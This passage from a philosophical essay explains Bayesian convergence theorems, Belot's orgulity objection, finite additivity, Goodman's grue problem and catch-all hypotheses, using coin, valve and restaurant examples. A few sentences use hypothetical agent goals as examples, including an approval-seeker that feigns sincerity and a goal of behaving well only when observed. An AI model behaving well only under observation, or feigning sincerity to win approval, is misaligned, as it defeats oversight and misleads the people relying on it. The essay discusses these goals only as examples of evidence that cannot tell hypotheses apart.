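Hawthorne's likelihood ratio convergence theorem, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a more useful guarantee. It applies after a finite amount of evidence, and it uses only likelihoods, so it doesn't depend on anyone's prior. The theorem compares the true hypothesis with one rival and sets a minimum for the probability, given the true hypothesis, that the evidence will count heavily against the rival. It doesn't require countable additivity.

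Its first part concerns rivals that rule out something the true hypothesis allows. Suppose researchers run m independent tests. If the true hypothesis holds, each test has a chance of at least d of producing an outcome that is impossible under the rival. The rival then survives any one test with probability at most 1 − d, and all m tests with probability at most (1 − d)ᵐ. So

P(rival refuted) ≥ 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ

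With d = 0.1 and m = 19 tests, 1 − (1 − d)^m is 0.865. Raising it to 0.99 takes 44 tests if d stays at 0.1, or 459 if d is 0.01.

Hawthorne's example is a theory on which protons decay, but so rarely that any given proton has only a tiny chance of decaying this year. The rival theory is that protons never decay. If the first theory is true, detectors that monitor trillions of protons for long enough will almost surely record a decay, which refutes the rival. If protons never decay, however, no observation will be strictly incompatible with a very slow rate of decay, and the evidence can only make that theory less and less probable.

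The second part of the theorem covers rivals of this kind, which forbid no outcome. It needs a measure of how well an observation distinguishes the two hypotheses. For each possible outcome, Hawthorne takes the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the true hypothesis to the rival. He then averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under the true hypothesis. For one toss of a coin with a three-quarters chance of heads, when the rival is that the coin is fair, the result is

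0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.189 bits

One bit of evidence doubles the odds. A head adds 0.58 bits in favour of "warped" and a tail subtracts 1 bit, so if the coin is warped, the average gain is 0.189 bits per toss. Hawthorne proves that the average gain for a true hypothesis can't be negative, and that it is zero only if the two hypotheses give every outcome the same probability.

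Let I be this average over n independent observations. The probability that the likelihood ratio of the rival to the truth falls below 2⁻ᵏ is then greater than

1 − q² / [n × (I − k/n)²]

as long as nI, the total expected information, is greater than k. (The number q, which has to be at least about 2.9, limits the force of single outcomes: none that can occur may be less than 2^(−q) times as probable under the rival as under the truth.) If I stays the same, the bound approaches 1 as n grows.

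The bound greatly overestimates how many tosses are needed. Suppose we want the fair coin's likelihood to fall below a thousandth of the warped coin's, so that k is 10. With q = 3, the formula guarantees this with 95% probability after about 5,200 tosses, but a direct calculation shows that roughly 125 are enough. Hawthorne acknowledges that the bound is loose. The theorem is meant to show, before anyone has picked particular hypotheses, that evidence will very probably separate any two that differ in their predictions. Once the results are in, only the actual likelihood ratio matters.

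Even a large amount of data may not be enough, because nI must still exceed k. For goals A and D, every observed action contributes zero bits, so the total stays at zero. If each observation is half as informative as the one before, the total always stays below twice the information in the first.

Hawthorne assumes two sorts of independence. Merely setting up another experiment must not change the probability of results from the others, and the results must be independent given each hypothesis. He also proves a version of the theorem without these assumptions, but researchers can usually satisfy them by treating results that depend on each other as one result, which makes n smaller. For example, if false positives on a blood test always repeat, a hundred tests of one patient count as a single observation.

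People may also disagree about the likelihoods. Hawthorne shows that they will still reach the same verdict if their likelihood ratios always favour the same hypothesis and they roughly agree on which results are informative. Suppose an agent gives a user unwelcome news on ten independent occasions. Two observers agree that an agent with goal A would do so 90% of the time, but for an agent with goal C, which wants approval, one puts the figure at 10% and the other at 30%. The likelihood ratio of C to A is about 1 to 3.5 billion for the first observer and 1 to 59,049 for the second, so both can reject C. But a third observer might think that a clever approval-seeker would give unwelcome news 95% of the time, in order to look sincere. For that observer, the ten occasions slightly favour C, and more of them would increase the disagreement.

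If the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the truth, and people agree on the likelihoods, this theorem is a good defence of high posteriors. A low prior for the true hypothesis only delays the result, by an amount we can calculate. Someone who starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the fair coin needs about 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds, which takes about 106 tosses of the warped coin on average. People can also revise their priors as they think of new arguments, provided they don't push the true hypothesis towards zero too quickly.

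### Priors that lead to the wrong answer

Hawthorne's theorem compares the truth with one rival at a time. Refuting each rival is enough if there are finitely many, but if there are infinitely many, there may always be some that the evidence hasn't refuted yet. The true hypothesis may also have a prior of exactly zero, as it does for anyone who spreads her probability evenly over all possible biases of a coin.

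Coin tosses and dice rolls can be treated as repeated trials with fixed but unknown chances and a finite number of possible outcomes. In such trials, the posterior will concentrate ever more tightly around the true chances if the prior gives positive probability to every region around them, however small. Belot (2013) reports this result, which David Freedman published in 1963, in *Bayesian Orgulity*. There are exceptions, since a fair coin could in principle land heads one third of the time forever, but the true chances give these exceptions probability zero. This is a much better guarantee than Doob's, which relied on the reasoner's prior to make the exceptions negligible.

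The guarantee fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances of those outcomes, some prior gives positive probability to every region around the first, yet updating from that prior leads to near certainty of the second when the first is true.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A machine prints whole numbers, and the chance of printing k is 1/2ᵏ, so 1 comes up half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. A reasoner gives a prior of 1/2 to a false hypothesis W, under which the chance of k is (1/4) × (3/4)ᵏ⁻¹. She divides the other half among hypotheses with a ceiling, under which the machine never prints a number above some K. A hypothesis with a high enough ceiling can be as close to the truth as we like, because the numbers it rules out would rarely come up. Using such hypotheses, her prior can cover every region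 of the possible chances. But she considers high ceilings extremely improbable, and makes the total prior for ceiling K proportional to 10^(−3^K).

Suppose the largest of the first thousand numbers is 11, which is typical. That eliminates every ceiling below 11, and the remaining ceilings have a combined prior of around 10^(−177,000). The best of them make the data about 10¹²⁵ times as probable as W does, which is far too little to offset their low prior. After a million numbers, that factor has grown to about 10^(125,000), but the largest number is typically about 21 by then, and the combined prior of the remaining ceilings is around 10^(−10 billion). The reasoner becomes more and more certain of W, although the numbers average 2 and W implies an average of 4. Doob's theorem still holds, because the exact truth had a prior of zero.

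Nobody would choose this prior deliberately, but Freedman also showed that the typical prior that covers every region fails for typical hypotheses. "Typical" here is a term from topology, the mathematics of closeness and limits. A property is typical if the exceptions form a "meagre" set, which is a union of sparse sets that we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. A set is sparse if every region, however small, contains a smaller region that the set misses completely.

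Some priors succeed in Freedman's problem whatever the true chances are, including close relatives of Carnap's. Belot reports a rule of thumb that covering every region is enough when the hypotheses differ only in a finite number of adjustable quantities, but not otherwise. The curve-fitting theorem of Diaconis and Freedman gives an example of the extra conditions a prior may have to meet. So in problems of this kind, a reasoner has to show that her prior leads to the truth, not just that it left every possibility open.

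### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot argues that Bayesians have to be certain of success even on problems where they typically fail. He calls this "orgulity", an old word for pride.

Suppose a reasoner wants to know whether a sequence of 0s and 1s will eventually settle on one digit and repeat it forever. Every finite beginning is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, whatever the reasoner has seen so far, some further data would bring the probability of "yes" to at least one half, and other data would bring it below one half.

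Here is a prior that meets this definition. With probability 1/2, a fair coin produces all the digits. Otherwise the coin gets stuck at some point and repeats either 0 or 1 for ever. If it gets stuck, it does so before the first toss with probability 1/2, before the second with probability 1/4, and so on. If the sequence so far ends in a run of r identical digits, and b digits came before that run, the odds that the coin gets stuck rather than staying fair are approximately 2^(r−b)/3. The reasoner therefore thinks the coin is more likely to be the kind that gets stuck when the current run is at least two digits longer than everything before it, and a single different digit makes her favour the fair coin again.

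Now she sees two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, sixteen 1s, and so on. After the two 0s, her probability that the sequence will settle on one digit is 0.6. The first 1 lowers it to 0.2, but by the fourth it has risen to 0.57. The next 0 lowers it to 0.015, and by the end of the eight 0s it is back at 0.57. Her probability keeps falling and recovering in this way for ever, so she never settles on the correct answer, which is that the sequence won't settle.

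Belot proves that for every open-minded prior, there is similarly an infinite data sequence on which the reasoner keeps changing her mind. The sequence starts with data that bring the probability of "yes" to at least one half. By the definition of open-mindedness, some continuation brings it below one half, and some further continuation brings it back up. Adding such continuations in turn, without end, produces the full sequence.

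A reasoner whose prior isn't open-minded can avoid this, but only if some finite run of digits leads her to a verdict that no later digits could reverse. She will then be wrong about some of the sequences that begin with that run. Belot shows that for every prior and every finite run of digits, the prior fails on at least one sequence that begins with that run.

For open-minded priors, the failures are also typical in the topological sense. Belot illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence. One player can keep the reasoner changing her mind forever, whatever the other adds, because after any block some continuation will change her mind again.

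By Doob's theorem, the same reasoner gives all her failures together a probability of zero. Belot objects that she therefore can't coherently admit that she might fail. A person could reasonably think that a certain prior is the best one for the problem and also that the data may mislead her, but she can't coherently think both if her prior is countably additive. Belot doesn't blame her for the failures themselves, since his proof also applies to non-Bayesian methods of guessing.

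Belot argues that a Bayesian can't dismiss the failures as sceptical fantasies like the brain in a vat, because in this problem, unlike the sceptical ones, observation eventually rules out every false hypothesis about what the sequence is. He also thinks it would be strange to ban open-minded priors. For example, someone may be recording a physical system that is probably chaotic but possibly periodic, and it's hard to see why rationality should require that some finite record could settle the matter for good.

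A ban wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose a Bayesian announces the probability of snow for the next day, every day. She is certain that in the long run her forecasts will match how often it snows, both on days for which her forecast is at least one half and on days for which it is lower. But if it snows on exactly the days for which her forecast is below one half, her forecasts will never match, whatever prior she started with.

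### Whether infinite sequences matter

Huttegger replies that nobody observes an infinite sequence. Infinite sequences are idealisations, useful when the number of observations has no fixed limit, and we shouldn't rely on distinctions that no finite number of observations could reveal. The distinction between success and failure is one of these, because if the prior gives every finite run of digits a positive probability, each run begins some sequences on which the reasoner succeeds and others on which she fails.

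Huttegger therefore turns to a framework that Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1948, in which individual infinite sequences aren't basic. Two events count as the same if there is zero probability that one occurs without the other. The failure set then counts as the impossible event, so convergence to the truth has no exceptions. Huttegger considers the objection that this only hides the failures more deeply. He answers that there is an independent reason to use the framework, which is to ignore differences that finite observation can't detect.

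That answer is only partly convincing. The prior determines which events have probability zero, and Belot objected that every prior gives its own failures probability zero. Some of the problem also appears in finite data, since the reasoner in the example has changed her mind 14 times by the 510th digit. And if infinite sequences are only idealisations, so is convergence in the infinite long run, which offers little reassurance about a posterior someone holds today. Huttegger himself warns against overstating the value of these theorems.

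His other objections to Belot are stronger. Nobody can be open-minded about every question, because that would require giving every infinite sequence a positive probability, and there are too many of them. Closing one's mind can also be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks that a coin has a fixed bias, and gives some probability to its having two heads or two tails. After seeing one head and one tail, she is certain that the tosses won't settle on one side forever, which is reasonable if her prior was sensible.

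Huttegger also doubts that topology has much to do with rational belief. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, mention a case that supports him. If a fair coin produces the digits, the proportion of 1s approaches one half with probability 1, yet the sequences with this property form a meagre set, which makes them topologically "atypical". Someone who knows the coin is fair should expect one of these sequences.

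### Giving up countable additivity

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, accepts that a reasoner may doubt whether she will converge to the truth. He points out that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who don't require countable additivity. (Brian Weatherson responds differently, by representing a modest reasoner with a set of probability functions instead of one.)

Bruno de Finetti had already rejected the requirement of countable additivity because of a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. It seems permissible to think that such a lottery is fair. But under countable additivity the tickets' probabilities must add up to 1, and equal probabilities can only add up to zero or infinity. With finite additivity alone, each ticket can have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win.

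Nielsen and Stewart think Belot's argument has the same structure as de Finetti's. On their reading, Belot claims only that giving a typical failure set positive probability should be permissible, not required. They prove that a finitely additive prior can give positive probability to all of its typical failure sets at once. They also show that for any ordinary prior, there is a finitely additive one that agrees with it about every finite run of digits but gives probability 1 to every typical set of sequences.

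Gong and colleagues reply that such priors can make a reasoner certain of falsehoods. For example, suppose a machine has two coins, one with a 10% chance of heads and the other with a 90% chance. It picks one at random, tosses it N times, and then tosses the other forever, where N is the winning number in de Finetti's lottery. The probability that the machine has switched coins by any particular toss is zero. A reasoner who sees mostly heads will therefore conclude that the 90% coin came first, and that the machine will toss the 10% coin in the long run.

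But N is finite, so the switch does happen, and from then on the reasoner mistakes the second coin for the first. If heads come up 90% of the time in the long run, she becomes certain that they come up 10% of the time, and vice versa. Her own prior assigns probability 1 to her ending up certain of a falsehood. Gong and colleagues report that the posterior in Elga's own example also converges to certainty of a falsehood with probability 1.

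They don't regard this as modesty, because a reasoner who has become certain of something false can't tell her situation apart from one in which it is true. Her decisions depend on her current probability, which is close to 0 or 1 in both cases, so her earlier admission that she might be deceived doesn't affect them.

They find another problem with priors that give probability 1 to every typical set. In a typical sequence, the proportion of 1s swings forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1. Someone with such a prior is certain that this will happen, and even a million strictly alternating digits would not make her doubt it. As Elga argued, finite additivity lets a Bayesian admit that she may fail, but these examples show that a prior that allows this admission can also prevent her from learning.

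The dispute over countable additivity doesn't affect the example of the coin that landed heads 72 times in 100, because the likelihood ratio against a fair coin is the same either way.

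## Rival hypotheses that predict the same observations

Belot describes a coin that is a nickel, a dime or a quarter and has a two-thirds bias towards either heads or tails. We learn only the results of the tosses. Suppose we think the two biases are equally likely and, whichever bias the coin has, we assign probability 0.5 to its being a quarter, 0.3 to a dime and 0.2 to a nickel. Each head doubles the odds of a heads bias and each tail halves them, so after 40 heads and 20 tails they are 2²⁰, or about a million, to 1. The probability that the coin is a quarter is still 0.5, and it will still be 0.5 after a million tosses.

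As with goals A and D, the likelihood ratio between a heads-biased quarter and a heads-biased dime is always 1, so the odds between them stay at 5 to 3. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, which occurs when two or more hypotheses imply the same chances for every possible record of observations.

Tosses can change the probability of a denomination if our prior links denomination to bias. Suppose we rule out nickels, and have heard that biased quarters mostly favour heads and biased dimes mostly favour tails. We give probability 0.4 to a heads-biased quarter, 0.1 to a heads-biased dime, 0.1 to a tails-biased quarter and 0.4 to a tails-biased dime. Once the tosses have established a heads bias, the probability of a quarter rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But the 4 to 1 odds for a heads-biased quarter over a heads-biased dime came from what we had heard, not from the tosses. If what we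 heard was just a rumour, the 0.8 is no more reliable than that rumour.

Belot accused Bayesians of being certain of success on problems where failure is typical, but he notes that they are willing to admit they may fail on this one. Someone with the first set of priors can work out before the first toss that her probability that the coin is a quarter will end up at 0.5. She also knows that she shouldn't pay for any tosses if she only cares about the denomination.

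### Goodman's recipe for making rivals

In 1946 Nelson Goodman imagined that someone had drawn a marble from a bowl on each of the 99 days up to and including VE Day, and that every marble was red. We would expect the next one to be red too. But we can also call a marble S if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All 99 marbles are S, so they look like an equally good reason to expect the next marble to be S, and therefore not red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* uses this example to show that the logical form of the evidence can't determine what it supports. Goodman's "grue" emeralds are a later version of the same puzzle.

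We can turn any hypothesis that fits the data into a rival that fits equally well by changing its prediction for a case nobody has observed yet. However much data we collect, there will always be more such rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares this to drawing curves through points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and although each new point eliminates infinitely many of them, infinitely many remain.

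Each green emerald examined before the date raises the probability of "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" by the same factor. If we start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "green", the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after a million such emeralds.

Green emeralds make "all emeralds are grue" more probable, but a generalization can gain probability from its instances without giving us any reason to expect new cases to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the example of a man in a room who is a third son, which is no reason to think that the other men there are third sons. Suppose there are three men, each with an independent 1/10 chance of being one. Learning that the first man is a third son raises the probability that all three are third sons from 1/1,000 to 1/100, but only because it removes one way for the generalization to be false. The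 chance for each of the others is still 1/10. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, therefore separates the question of what distinguishes "all emeralds are green" from "all emeralds are grue" from the question of what we should predict about the next emerald. Both answers depend on the prior, which has to connect the emeralds we've seen with those we haven't.

Goodman argued that banning predicates whose definitions mention a date would not solve the problem, because which predicates those are depends on the language. He introduced "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" using the date, as grue if examined before it and bleen otherwise.

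### Rivals that differ only later

A single emerald examined after the date would decide between "green" and "grue", so the two hypotheses predict the same observations only until then. We can therefore ask how much a long run of successful predictions counts against all the rivals that no observation so far could have ruled out.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a valve will open every time. She gives "always" a prior of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 over hypotheses of the form "it first fails at use k". These are made by Goodman's recipe: "first fails at use 500" agrees with "always" for 499 uses. After n successes, every hypothesis with k up to n is gone, so

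P(always | n successes) = 0.1 / (0.1 + prior left on k > n)

Suppose an engineer gives "always succeeds" a prior of 0.1 and divides the other 0.9 among rivals that predict the first failure on trial k. If the prior halves with each k, as it did for the ravens, the rivals that survive ten successes have a total prior of only 0.9/1,024, and the probability of "always" is 0.99. If a second engineer makes the prior proportional to 1/(k(k + 1)), the rivals that survive n successes have a total prior of 0.9/(n + 1). The second engineer gives "always" a probability of only 0.55 after ten successes and needs 890 successes to reach 0.99.

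The first engineer's prior assumes that any imperfect valve has a one-half chance of failing at each use. Such a valve would very probably fail within ten uses, so ten successes are almost conclusive evidence that the valve is perfect. The second engineer's prior spreads probability evenly over all possible failure rates, including one failure in a thousand uses, and ten successes are hardly any evidence against a valve that fails so rarely. If the valve is perfect, both engineers will approach certainty as they keep testing it. But after ten uses, the first engineer's 0.99 depends heavily on her assumption that faulty valves fail quickly, which she would have to support from experience with other valves.

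### Rivals that no available test can reach

Now suppose the valve might have a hidden defect that makes it jam above 300 bar, although it always works at lower pressures. The engineer's pump only goes up to 200 bar. She gives this defect a prior of 0.05, keeps 0.1 for "always" (which now means at any pressure), and spreads the remaining 0.85 over the first failure as before, halving with each k. Success at 200 bar is certain under both "always" and the hidden defect, so testing never removes the defect's 0.05 from the denominator:

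P(always | n successes) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05 + prior left on k > n) < 0.1/0.15 = 2/3

| Successful uses | Halving prior | Prior proportional to 1/(k(k + 1)) | Halving prior with hidden defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

Meanwhile, a thousand flawless tests raise the probability of the hidden defect from 0.05 to one third, so the engineer is nearly seven times as confident as she was at the start that the valve will jam at high pressure. Her arithmetic is right. The tests eliminated the other ways the valve could be faulty, and "always" and the hidden defect shared the freed probability in proportion to their priors.

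In general, if "always" has prior p and the rivals that no test can distinguish from it have a combined prior u, the probability of "always" cannot exceed p/(p + u). For that probability to reach 0.99, u must be at most p/99, or about 0.001 here. Elimination therefore justifies confidence only against rivals that the tests can distinguish from "always". How confident the engineer can be that the other rivals are all false depends on their priors.

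A rival whose predictions differ only much later has the same effect until then. For example, the hypothesis that a seal is certain to fail at exactly its 5,000th use, with a prior of 0.05, also keeps the probability of "always" below two thirds for the first 4,999 uses. The 5,000th use would distinguish the two hypotheses, but someone who has to install the valve this week can't wait for it.

Lin's raven problem has no such ceiling, because the scientist assumes that any exception would eventually be seen. Lin gives this assumption a probability of 1, which the scientist may later revise. The engineer's equivalent assumption would be that repeated testing at 200 bar would eventually reveal any defect, but it would not reveal this one.

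### Giving contrived rivals a low prior

The obvious reply is that we shouldn't take contrived rivals seriously. The philosopher André Kukla pointed out that any theory T has a rival on which the world follows T while someone is observing it and behaves differently the rest of the time. In work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kyle Stanford argues that such rivals just raise the same doubt as Descartes's evil demon. That doubt applies to every claim to knowledge, so it isn't a special problem for scientific theories.

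That seems right about Kukla's all-purpose rival. But the hidden defect has much the same structure, since the valve works whenever the engineer can test it, and jamming at high pressure is an ordinary fault. Goal D is likewise to behave well only when observed, as plenty of people do. We therefore can't tell from a hypothesis's structure alone how low its prior should be. We have to ask whether anything we know of could make it true. We know of nothing that would turn emeralds blue on a particular date, but an engineer can easily explain how high pressure might jam a valve.

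If the hidden defect's prior is low enough, the problem is negligible in practice. With a prior of 0.0001 for the defect, the ceiling for "always" is 0.999. But the combined prior of all such rivals has to be low. A thousand possible hidden defects, mutually exclusive and with a prior of 0.0001 each, have a combined prior of 0.1, which lowers the ceiling to 0.5. The low prior also needs a justification other than the valve's test record, since that record is equally probable with or without the defect.

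Simplicity could give us a reason to prefer one hypothesis, but what counts as simple depends on the language we use. Goodman proposed entrenchment instead. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have made many more predictions using it, or words for the same things. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, Goodman prefers the one with the better-entrenched predicate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this comes very close to saying that we should make predictions with the predicates we already use. Goodman might not have minded, since he thought that we justify rules of inference by bringing them into line with the inferences we accept, and that they need no further justification. But people with a long tradition of saying "grue" could defend the opposite predictions in the same way.

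Attempts to find a deeper difference run into a similar problem. *Counterfactuals and Grue* discusses defending our practice by appeal to counterfactuals, claims about what would have been the case in other circumstances. The worry is that someone who says "grue" can appeal to matching counterfactuals. This isn't a problem for Samir Okasha, who holds that the warrant for an inductive inference depends on what the reasoner already believes. His view is close to Norton's conclusion that induction relies on background facts, but Okasha relies on beliefs, which may be false.

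Even if entrenchment justifies ignoring grue, it doesn't help the engineer, because the words in "jams above 300 bar" are as familiar as those in "always opens".

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin have a better answer. They argue that evidence can support one of two theories more strongly even when both have the same observable consequences, because one may follow from a more general theory that has independent support. For example, the engineer may have a well-tested theory of metals which implies that a valve of this design can withstand 500 bar. That would be a strong reason to give the hidden defect a very low prior. But it relies on evidence from outside the tests of this valve, which someone must have gathered and shown to apply here.

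### Waiting for a better experiment

Laudan and Leplin also argue that whether two theories are empirically equivalent depends on the current state of science. The background assumptions we use to derive predictions change over time, and new instruments let us observe more. For example, we could learn a coin's denomination by weighing it, even though we can't learn it from tosses. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds, and physicists took the result to show that light is faster in air. This counted against the particle theory or, as Duhem insisted, its background assumptions.

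The engineer would also learn far more from testing with a stronger pump than from more tests at 200 bar. Once the other rivals are practically ruled out, the probability of "always" is about two thirds. One success at 350 bar would raise it to nearly 1, while ten thousand more successes at 200 bar would leave it unchanged.

However, the probability of "always" stays at two thirds until the engineer tests the valve at higher pressure. The prospect of a better test isn't evidence, because today's probability should already equal the average of the probabilities the engineer might assign after the test.

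Critics of Laudan and Leplin also point out that a theory can have an empirically equivalent rival at every stage of science, even if it isn't the same rival each time. Goodman's recipe shows how easily this can happen to hypotheses that merely fit the same data, because whenever one date for "grue" has passed, we can choose a later one. Some hypotheses may be impossible to separate by any experiment. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. In John Earman's example, general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever couldn't tell apart.

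So it's often worth looking for a new experiment, but this reply assumes that one exists and, if we have a decision to make, that we will find it in time.

In cases like Newton's, the supposed rivals may really be one theory in two formulations, which would leave nothing to decide. A chapter co-written by Magnus (2010) calls this the "identical rivals" response and suggests that Einstein's arguments for special and general relativity can be read this way. It also sets out an argument adapted from Norton that the response is presumptively always appropriate, and one from Laudan and Leplin that it never is. The examples in this section suggest that it is appropriate only sometimes. Absolute rest and constant absolute motion are plausibly the same state of affairs under two descriptions, but a nickel and a dime plainly aren't, and neither are a sound valve and one that jams at 300 bar.

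### Settling for predictions

We may not need to know which hypothesis is true if they all make the same prediction about what we care about. After ten successes, the second engineer (with the slower prior and no hidden defect to consider) assigns a probability of only 0.55 to "always" but 0.96 to a success at the next use. In the same way, people who never agree about hypotheses can come to agree about what they will observe.

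That 0.96 is only for the next use, though. The probability that the next hundred uses will all succeed is 0.59, and for longer runs it falls towards 0.55, the probability of the "always" hypothesis.

Van Fraassen recommends something similar for science as a whole. He holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that we can use a theory fully without believing its claims about what can't be observed. This works well for Newton's physics, where no observation depends on the absolute velocity of the universe. Critics reply that a theory could fit all the evidence so far and still be wrong about future observations, so believing all its claims about observable things is also risky. Van Fraassen accepts that risk as the smallest we can take while still making full use of the theory.

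The valve shows why the critics' point matters. A jam at 350 bar would be observable, but nobody has yet run the valve at that pressure. The engineer therefore has to limit her near certainty to conditions like those she tested. She can be nearly certain that the valve will open at 200 bar, but only two thirds confident that it will open at 350. If it is going into a system that never exceeds 200 bar, her confidence about 200 bar is enough, provided she has separate evidence that the system stays within that limit.

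## Hypotheses missing from the list

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, use a restaurant inspection to show what can go wrong with a short list of hypotheses. A food safety inspector tests five dishes for salmonella, using test strips that she assumes work perfectly. Each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips come out positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, if the kitchen is careful and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. An inspector who began with even odds should now favour "careless" by more than three million to one.

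Most people would suspect the strips. If contamination had made every strip in the batch turn positive whatever it touched, five positives would have been certain. But contamination wasn't on the inspector's list, so her calculation didn't account for it.

The inspector's figure of three million to one is correct as a comparison of "careless" with "careful". It makes "careless" nearly certain only if one of the two is true. If neither is true, the false hypotheses still get all the probability. Unlike the engineer, who had the hidden defect on her list but couldn't test for it, the inspector could easily test for contamination but hasn't thought of it.

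### The catch-all hypothesis

The simplest repair is to add "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that something on the list is true. Philosophers call this addition the catch-all hypothesis. Abner Shimony discussed it in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind.

The catch-all also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of five positives if the truth is something the inspector hasn't considered. That probability is 1 if the strips are contaminated and 0 if they are duds that never turn positive. The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all such possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can calculate it when some of the possibilities are ones nobody has thought of. Wesley Salmon remarked in 1990 that we would have to predict the future of science to do it. Shimony advised against even giving the catch-all a numerical prior.

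Suppose that we give it one anyway. Our favoured hypothesis H has a prior of 0.9 and gave the evidence a probability of 0.01. The catch-all has the remaining 0.1, and its unknown likelihood is x. Then

P(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × x) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1x)

Suppose H has a prior of 0.9 and gives the data a probability of 0.01. The remaining 0.1 goes to a catch-all for every hypothesis missing from the list, which gives the data an unknown probability x. The posterior of H is 1 if x is 0, 0.9 if x is 0.01, 0.5 if x is 0.09, and about 0.08 if x is 1. So even when we know both priors and the exact likelihood of H, the posterior could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 1.

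If H's likelihood had been 0.9 instead of 0.01, its posterior would have been at least 0.81/0.91, or 0.89, whatever x is. So the catch-all is most worrying when the evidence was improbable under the favoured hypothesis, which leads only because the evidence was even less probable under its listed rivals. This is true of "Careless", which gave five positives a probability of about one in three thousand.

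However, a low likelihood alone isn't enough to cast doubt on the list. Any particular sequence of 100 heads and tails has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the coin is fair, and that is no reason to doubt that it's fair. Five positives are suspicious because, if the kitchen was careless, there was a 74% chance of at most one. Similarly, Wenmackers and Romeijn say that the need for a new hypothesis typically arises when the evidence was very improbable under every listed hypothesis and the reasoner could have received much more probable evidence.

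Salmon's own solution was to compare theories only with each other. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the catch-all and P(E) both drop out, and we can calculate every remaining number. This is a sound way to choose between two theories. But the inspector has to decide whether to close the restaurant, so she needs the probability that the kitchen is careless, which comparing "careless" with "careful" doesn't give her.

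### Theories that nobody had conceived

How large should the catch-all's prior be? Pierre Duhem raised this problem when he asked why light would have to be a wave even if an experiment like Foucault's had refuted the particle theory outright. He argued that two hypotheses in physics never exhaust the possibilities the way two contradictory theorems in geometry do. He was right to ask, since physicists now think that light is neither a stream of particles nor a wave in the sense either side intended.

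Kyle Stanford turned this worry into a historical argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists have often accepted a theory because it did better than every rival they could think of. Later scientists replaced it with a theory that nobody had conceived of when the first was accepted, even though the evidence available then supported both about equally well. This happened several times in mechanics between Aristotle and Einstein. Stanford calls the missing theories unconceived alternatives, and he infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

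Stanford's most detailed cases come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this theory, children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies produced the material the children grew from. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered the alternative that parent and child both develop from the same inherited material, so that the resemblance has a common cause. No amount of evidence could have raised this idea's probability for Darwin, because he had never assigned it even a low one.

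Nobody can dismiss unconceived alternatives as far-fetched, as Stanford did with Kukla's all-purpose rivals, because later scientists came to believe them.

One reply is that modern science has far more people searching for theories than Darwin's circle did. Stanford has answered that grant committees and peer review push those people towards safe variations on accepted ideas. I don't think the historical record settles which effect is stronger. It also provides little evidence about subjects where we can list the options. A mechanic who knows that one of four tyres has a puncture, and finds three of them sound, can be confident about the fourth. Stanford accepts that elimination is reliable in such cases. His argument supports giving the catch-all a substantial prior when we have no independent reason to think that the list is complete.

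### Certainty about the closest falsehood

Statisticians usually leave out the catch-all hypothesis, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero. They call a model misspecified if the truth isn't among the hypotheses with positive probability. The posterior then usually becomes confident in one bad hypothesis instead of staying undecided between several, which hides the mistake.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, a 0.4 chance of heads and a 0.7 chance. She tosses it 100 times and gets 50 heads. The likelihood ratio of 0.4 to 0.7 is

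(0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ × (0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ ≈ 794

If she started with even odds, her odds are now about 800 to 1 in favour of 0.4, which is false. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they would be about 10²⁹ to 1. Someone who saw only her posterior could not tell whether she had found the truth.

In 1966 Robert Berk proved a theorem that covers such cases. Under certain conditions, the posterior gathers on whichever listed hypothesis is closest to the truth. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a hypothesis H is

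D(truth ‖ H) = Σ P(x | truth) × log₂ [P(x | truth) / P(x | H)]

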